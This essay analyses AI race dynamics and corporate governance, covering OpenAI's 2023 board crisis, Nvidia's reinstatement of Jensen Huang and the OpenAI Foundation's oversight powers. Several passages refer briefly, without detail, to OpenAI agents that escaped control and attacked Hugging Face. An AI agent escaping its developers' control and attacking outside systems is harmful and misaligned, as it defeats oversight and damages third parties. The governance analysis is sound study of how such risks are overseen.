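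So far the example has assumed that the two companies care only about money, but their leaders may also dread a catastrophe for its own sake. With the numbers above, a leader who considers a catastrophe as bad as losing at least another $90 billion would slow down if the rival did. To slow down while the rival raced, a leader would have to consider it as bad as losing more than another $230 billion. A leader between these two thresholds therefore wouldn't end the race by acting alone, but if both companies had such leaders, they could keep a mutual promise to slow down without any penalty for breaking it.

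Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

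If two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d and uses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be about s − d, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is therefore not worth it when s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can set its safety level at d/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

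With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. That chance falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4, and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or below. Until safety reaches its maximum, halving enmity raises it as much as doubling the lead. Enmity depends partly on who is in charge. In these terms, OpenAI's charter promise to help a safety-conscious rival was a promise to behave as if enmity were low.

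Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams, or giving teams more information about one another's capabilities, can make disaster more likely. The finding about information is a problem for people who want AI companies to be more transparent. The first step that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, publishing only who can stop a model, avoids this problem because it doesn't reveal what the model can do.

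### How much time a lead buys

A company that slows down alone risks being overtaken, because the leading companies' models are very close in capability. On 19 November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon one point behind Astra on the second index. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much further behind, and none had yet reached the level of Anthropic's Fable models.

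American companies as a group have more room to slow down. In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese companies 6 to 7 months behind. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow closely behind American companies. They can now train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

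Suppose American companies lead Chinese ones by seven months, and they halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. By then the slowdown has delayed American progress by seven months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. But if Chinese companies also slowed by a quarter because they had fewer new American models to copy, the lead would last 28 months and the delay would reach 14 months. A useful slowdown without China is therefore possible only if Chinese companies depend heavily on American ones. According to ChinaTalk, they do, and the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. That conclusion relies on an uncertain estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese companies, and they may find other ways to keep up.

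Leaders retain some influence even in a race. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its rivals. Leaders can also speed up a race or make it safer. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but says it also helps Anthropic spread good practices. When recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei is an interested party, and Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also induces other companies to race towards superintelligence.

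A chief executive may affect the pace most by supporting or opposing rules that bind every company. Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. If the race argument is right, who sits on one company's board matters less than who can make every company slow down together, such as the officials who would hold the federal stop powers some members of Congress have proposed.

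### Adoption and defence outside the companies

Narayanan and Kapoor think both sides pay too much attention to developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise their buildings and working practices around it. A new AI method likewise has little effect until companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them and institutions adapt. At each stage, regulators, employers and customers can reject a use or make it safer.

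Some firms are still at an early stage of adopting AI. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quotes Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, as saying he occasionally meets Fortune 100 companies that don't use AI coding agents at all. His evidence is anecdotal, but it runs against his employer's interest in making adoption look fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user plans to use it for marketing or phishing, so the model's developer can't reliably prevent the harm. Email filters and banks' security checks can block phishing whichever company's model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and make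 everyone depend on those companies' defences. If they are right, the best protection against a reckless chief executive is to depend less on any single company.

By November 2025 they had narrowed their disagreement with several writers who expect very rapid progress, including Kokotajlo. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups agreed that alignment was unsolved and that transparency and auditing were worthwhile. They also agreed that "strong AGI", an AI with human-like abilities across the board, would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the remaining dispute is about how soon such a system could arrive.

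The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for the adoption argument, because the harm came before any customer could reject the agents. But Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security measures at OpenAI and Hugging Face would have limited the damage.

Developers also influence how much time defenders have. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A company that withholds such a model gives others a chance to repair their software first. Altman has made the same case for slowing down, saying society needs time "to harden" against new capabilities.

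Holding back a model gives others time to install security updates only until a comparable model becomes available elsewhere. Mowshowitz reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, compromised the Firefox browser, and no company can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A hospital that takes a year to install a security update would gain little from a six-month delay.

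## Can a board overrule a chief executive? OpenAI in November 2023

Any plan to make an AI company safer by improving its board assumes that the board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. It had the legal power to do so, but by the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

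### Four votes out of six

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., then controlled the whole organisation, including the for-profit company in which Microsoft had invested. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so no investor could vote its directors out. Its bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three left during the year, leaving Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman, and four others: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. The majority needed to remove Altman fell from five votes in January to four by November, so these four could now remove him if they all agreed.

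Sutskever said in a sworn deposition in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The majority for dismissal was still narrow. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, there would have been only three votes for dismissal.

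Brockman and Sutskever also had some claim to remove Altman. Years earlier, according to the *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes, he had privately told them that he would step down if both asked him to. The board was alarmed when it later learned of this "shadow board". The promise was useless in 2023 because Brockman sided with Altman.

### The memos

The independent directors had already heard Sutskever's complaints when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a second memo, about Brockman.

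Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had supplied most or all of the screenshots. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time".

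Sutskever checked very little of what Murati told him. In one section of the memo, he accused Altman of misleading her about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever never asked Kwon and did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He also repeated claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, but did not check them with Brockman or with the executive who was Murati's source for the claim about Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

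The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up and recalled no discussion of doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Much of the written case therefore depended on one witness, Murati, who was about to become interim chief executive. The accusations may still be true, and she has since repeated the one about the safety board under oath.

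### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday the directors told Altman of their decision on a video call, minutes before it took effect. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. Murati took over as interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

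According to the *New Yorker* account that thezvi quotes, Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He said he spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. On one tense call, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying it.

By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return, but they were also considering a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders joined a call that weekend about merging the two companies and taking over the leadership of OpenAI. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly disputed this. According to Marketing AI Institute, she says that she did not arrange the call and that the other directors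 did not support a merger. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever recalled that they ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Nadella openly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, was also working for Altman's return. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

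On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reports. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever, who also signed, testified at trial that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal that gave Altman and Brockman their jobs back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. As concessions to the old board, neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later, when the investigation ended.

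### Safety, honesty or a badly prepared board

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the dismissal, concluded that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, according to the summary the company published in March 2024. Outsiders had first suspected that the board acted over safety. Within days of the dismissal, press reports linked it to a secret research project called Q*, which some employees regarded as a possible breakthrough.

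The directors have mostly talked about Altman's honesty. Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no single cause" and described a "pattern of behavior" related to his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight. WilmerHale likewise blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board.

Honesty and safety are hard to separate, though, because some of what the directors say they were not told concerned safety. According to *The New Yorker*, Altman once briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. McCauley heard about it from an employee as she was leaving the meeting. Even a director who did not think the release was dangerous could conclude that she could not rely on Altman for the information she needed to oversee safety. So even if WilmerHale is right that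 no particular danger prompted the dismissal, the board's ability to oversee safety may still have been at stake.

A third explanation is that the board was badly prepared. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

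Distrust of Altman is the best-supported explanation for why the directors acted, and their poor preparation helps to explain why the decision lasted only four days. The two explanations are compatible, since a board can have a good reason to dismiss someone and still do it badly.

WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive it has no obligation to dismiss, so the lawyers did not find that the old board had been wrong. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman and restored him to his board seat.

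There are reasons to be careful with the review. The deal that brought Altman back also created the board that commissioned it. OpenAI released only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, and according to *The New Yorker*, there was no written report. Altman said he believed that the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this an "outright lie". Some board members told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another necessary. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review.

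### What *Musk v. Altman* added

Much of the sworn evidence about the dismissal exists because Elon Musk sued OpenAI over a different matter. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now runs a rival company, xAI. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit into a business that enriched its executives and investors. He also sued Microsoft. The main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable assets for something other than their agreed purpose.

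Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. If he had won all three, a court would have removed Altman after the board had failed to do so.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so he needed to show harm after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a cut-off of November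 2021 for a third claim. The jurors found that any harm had come before these dates.

The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and did not concern whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. xAI's appeal there in the summer is part of a different case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

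For the events of 2023, the testimony matters more than the verdict. Sutskever and Toner explained their reasons under oath for the first time in the lawsuit. Sutskever confirmed the central accusations in his memo, although he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties gave him more reason to play down the accusations than to exaggerate them. But he was testifying about what he had believed in 2023, and much of that came from Murati.

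### Why a lawful decision failed to hold

The distinction between formal and real authority, which the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled in a 1997 paper, helps to explain why a board with every legal power may decide very little.

In their model, applied here to a board and its chief executive, there are several possible projects, and nobody can tell without information which would be disastrous. The board has probability E of learning enough to choose, and the executive has probability e. An informed board picks the project it prefers. If only the executive is informed, the board approves whatever the executive proposes, because that is likely to be better than choosing blindly or doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

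The executive therefore decides in effect whenever the executive is informed and the board is not. If whether one is informed is independent of whether the other is, the chance of this is (1 − E)e. The results below assume an executive who is informed 90% of the time.

| Chance that the board is informed | Board decides | Executive decides | Nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
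| 5% | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |

The board has the same formal authority in both rows. To decide as often as the executive, it would need E = 0.9(1 − E), which means being informed roughly 47% of the time. Few part-time directors are likely to be that well informed about a company whose research changes every month.

If an executive lowered the board's chance of being informed from 20% to 5% by leaving things out of briefings, the executive would gain 13.5 percentage points of real authority without any change to the bylaws. Toner and McCauley describe something similar at OpenAI, where they say they heard about the release of ChatGPT and the test in India from other people.

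In Aghion and Tirole's full model, closer monitoring by the board is not always better, because both sides choose how much effort to put into becoming informed, and executives who expect the board to overrule them put in less. That is a serious drawback for a company that depends on its researchers' initiative, but it matters less when the decision is whether a model is too dangerous to release, because missing the danger does more harm than losing a good idea.

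The model may also explain why a dispute over candour could end in a dismissal. An uninformed board accepts the executive's proposals because it expects them to be reasonably good. Once it stops believing that, it can block proposals it does not understand or replace the executive. OpenAI's directors tried to replace Altman after Sutskever and Murati had given them information that did not come through him.

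Aghion and Tirole assumed that a board's decision takes effect once the board has made it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it. OpenAI's directors considered themselves informed, and they used their right. But they could not stop other people from leaving, and without OpenAI's employees and Microsoft's money, the board would have had little left to govern.

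An employee deciding whether to leave had to guess what the others would do. Suppose a job and shares at OpenAI are worth 100 if the company survives and nothing if most employees go, while a job elsewhere is worth 40. Leaving is then better if the employee thinks there is more than a 60% chance that most colleagues will go. If the outside job were worth only 20, that chance would have to exceed 80%. Microsoft's new department made it easier for employees to imagine following Altman, and a letter with 745 names showed them what their colleagues were likely to do.

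Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee could therefore want Altman back without having a view on whether he had misled the board. Toner has said that other employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The 97% figure is therefore better evidence of the pressure on the board than of employees' opinions of Altman's honesty.

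Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so some of the 745 were probably bluffing. Even if only half had meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 370 people, or 48% of its staff. The directors could not have refused the letter's demands without risking that loss.

The directors could have let the company be destroyed, because their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure that very advanced AI benefits humanity, and they had no shareholders to protect. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He remembered Toner answering that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

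Toner's position is coherent, since a nonprofit that exists to make a technology safe should sometimes be willing to close. But closing OpenAI would have served the mission only if it had slowed or improved the work, and Microsoft had just hired Altman to run a new AI department. If the directors had held out, many of the same people might soon have been doing much the same research there, where no nonprofit board would have had even formal authority over it.

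Better preparation might have changed the outcome. If the directors had interviewed the people named in the memo, they could have given employees and Microsoft at least one documented example. They could also have found a successor who supported the decision. Neither Murati nor Shear supported it, and other candidates reportedly turned the job down. But both steps would have meant telling more people in advance, and Sutskever had kept the memo secret because he thought Altman would stop the process if he heard of it. A stronger case might have divided the staff, but Microsoft could still have hired anyone who left.

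### Nvidia in November 2026

Almost exactly three years later, Nvidia's board also took back a founder soon after he had left. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that run AI models, though it is not a frontier AI company. It is an ordinary listed company whose directors answer to shareholders.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and co-founder, resigned on 12 November 2026. He had admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and *The New York Times* had then reported an alleged second affair, with an Nvidia executive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the board was reportedly preparing to remove him when he resigned. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days.

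A petition to bring Huang back began the day after he resigned, and many current and former employees and investors signed it, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid*. On 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return. Later that day Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board had unanimously accepted his resignation and did not intend to reinstate him.

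The board changed its mind in six days. Over the weekend President Trump publicly urged it to rehire Huang, and Vice President JD Vance also pressed the directors to rehire him. On 23 November, 11 days after the resignation, they voted unanimously to reinstate him. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He said he had spoken with the board "directly and indirectly", according to Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO*.

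Nvidia described a smaller role for the government. According to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, the company said that the directors had held several discussions with Huang and were satisfied with his candour. It added that input from senior officials had convinced them that his return posed no national security risk. The timing gives some support to Trump's claim, although he likes to take credit and holds Nvidia shares. The petition and the fall in the share price had both begun before the board refused on 17 November, whereas the heaviest White House pressure came afterwards. The federal government also decides which of Nvidia's advanced chips can go to China, so directors would have found a request from the president hard to ignore.

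Nvidia's directors may also have been doing their job. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the shares rose by more than 31% on the day Huang returned. A board with duties to shareholders can reasonably consider that. Kathleen Day, who lectures on corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the directors gave the share price too much weight, and called the decision a "short-term boost" that resembled "wallpapering over mold". OpenAI's directors had no duty to raise the value of anyone's shares, so their reversal is harder to justify unless they believed, as Sutskever did, that the mission depended on the company's survival.

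Like Altman, Huang returned under somewhat closer supervision. An independent committee of the board is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him, and another will oversee national security and export risks. As of 1 December 2026, Huang was due to testify about the affair before a Senate committee on 3 December, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, had promised to investigate both Nvidia's leadership and the Trump administration.

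The directors at both companies kept their full legal powers throughout and approved the chief executive's return themselves. The pressure on them came mainly from employees and a large investor at OpenAI, and from the stock market and the White House at Nvidia. The two cases are good evidence that a board's legal right to choose the chief executive is not enough to make its choice last.

The two cases are much weaker evidence of how often boards fail. If decisions like these held half the time, two in a row would still fail 25% of the time. The cases are also famous because the chief executives came back, whereas a dismissal that holds is soon forgotten. Altman and Huang were both celebrated co-founders whom many employees and investors identified with the company, and a board would probably find it easier to remove a hired manager with no such following.

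Neither board was trying to stop a model. A board may find it easier to halt a release than to dismiss the chief executive who wants it, because removing a founder threatens employees' shares and loyalties, while few people would resign over a two-month delay. But the board would still need the chief executive to carry out the order. If the chief executive refused, the board would have to threaten dismissal, and everyone at OpenAI remembers that dismissal failed in 2023.

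## The powers of OpenAI's nonprofit since 2025

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive directly, because the nonprofit managed the whole organisation. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a separate public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, mainly by choosing its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, but most of the Foundation's directors sit on the board of the company they are supposed to restrain.

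### Why two attorneys general had a say

A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit in 2015, the attorney general acts for the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those from other states, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

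OpenAI wanted a new structure partly because the old one capped investors' profits, in Microsoft's case at 100 times its initial investment. A scholar of nonprofit accountability wrote in The Conversation that $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without profit caps. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run everything, while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder.

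Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) still rejected many of its critics' legal arguments, writing that they "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

### What the agreement settled

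Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum on 27 October 2025, and Jennings published a statement with very similar terms the next day. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the resulting structure with the old one and with the December 2024 plan. The table gives its main findings. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can.

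| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Agreement of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Mission alone counts in safety decisions |
| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers above |
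| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, whose holder alone can appoint the company's directors. This power doesn't depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. It could own 1% of the company and still choose the whole board. The scholar in The Conversation confuses ownership with the power to appoint directors when arguing that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only about a quarter of the stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares that carry votes on directors.

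The other shareholders can interfere in one way, by voting to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share votes and the Foundation opposes a removal, the required 66.7% must come from the remaining 74% of shares, so about 90% of those must be in favour. Microsoft held 27% when the restructuring closed, so no removal could have passed against both Microsoft and the Foundation. Even after a successful vote, the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

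A greater danger is that the Foundation's own board might give up its control, since the memorandum lets the board decide whether to surrender the Class N shares. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a new mission, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan. The memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the plan. He also meets members of the Foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior staff every quarter, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent.

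On safety, the memorandum promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions. The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to the release of a model that OpenAI's own rules would allow. What else it can stop is less clear. Its powers cover the safety of "model development and deployment", which could include training and internal testing, but the memorandum expressly lets it halt only a release. On a narrow reading, the committee had no authority to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The details are in a contract and a board resolution of September 2024, neither of which OpenAI has published.

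### From test results to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, sets out how the company decides whether to release a model. If a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, employees run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a danger threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.

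If the model has reached the "High" level, employees write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how well those safeguards work. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, and members serve one-year terms. A member who objects too often could therefore lose the seat within months without being dismissed.

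The chief executive can also relax the safeguards in some cases. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework does not require the board to approve a release that relies on this exception.

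The framework lets the Safety and Security Committee see how decisions are made, review them and demand reports, and it lets the board reverse a decision "where necessary". This reads as a power to step in after the chief executive has decided. The memorandum, written six months later, gives the committee a stronger power, a right of approval, which means the company needs its agreement. OpenAI has not updated the framework to match.

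The framework also did not specify safeguards for its highest level, "Critical". OpenAI promised in it to publish a further update before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that by September 2026 OpenAI had put its Astra model at that level in cybersecurity without updating the framework. OpenAI did restrict work with Astra, but it devised the restrictions as the need arose.

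OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. At the end of September, it was still working out how to codify its new practices, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. One of these practices is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

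OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by 18 November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the current practice. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This improves on a procedure aimed mostly at releases. However, OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The 2025 framework has the advisory group review every release it covers, so the new version could be stricter about training but looser about who has to be consulted.

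### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that many other times, its requests for more information before its final review had also caused a delay. He reported no pushback from the company.

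This weakens one criticism of the new structure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony, given under oath, is some evidence that it has. His mention of a final review also suggests that the committee looks at models before their release, even if the framework implies otherwise.

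But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Altman may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused him little trouble. There is no public record of the committee cancelling a release, halting a training run or overruling a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, but describes this as the company's own decision.

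The committee also can't act on problems it doesn't know about. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the attack, when the committee might still have prevented it.

### Nine directors on both boards

As of October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined in September. The memorandum bars Kolter, as the committee's chair, from the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Christiano is a non-voting observer on that board, Stokel-Walker reports.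 His appointment met a requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, about six weeks before the deadline.

If the Foundation decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to remove a director of the company. Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four people who also sit on the company's board. Kolter needs fewer allies on the committee because it is smaller. When OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, according to The Decoder. It still had four members a year later, according to Fortune (2025). If they are the same four today, three of them sit on both boards, and those three would still have a majority if Christiano joined.

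OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the complaint about divided loyalty. Its certificate of incorporation requires the company's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, so a director has the same duty on both boards in those decisions. The overlap may even help with poor information, which was one of the old board's weaknesses, because a director who attends the company's board meetings is more likely to learn about a problem than one who sees only what the company sends to the Foundation.

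Having the same duty in both roles doesn't remove directors' commercial incentives. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from the Musk trial that D'Angelo, Altman and Greg Brockman own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large customers of OpenAI. Several directors therefore have personal or business reasons to want OpenAI to do well commercially, although this doesn't show that anyone made a bad safety decision.

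The memorandum requires a majority of directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties to each, which the company's compliance officer helps provide.

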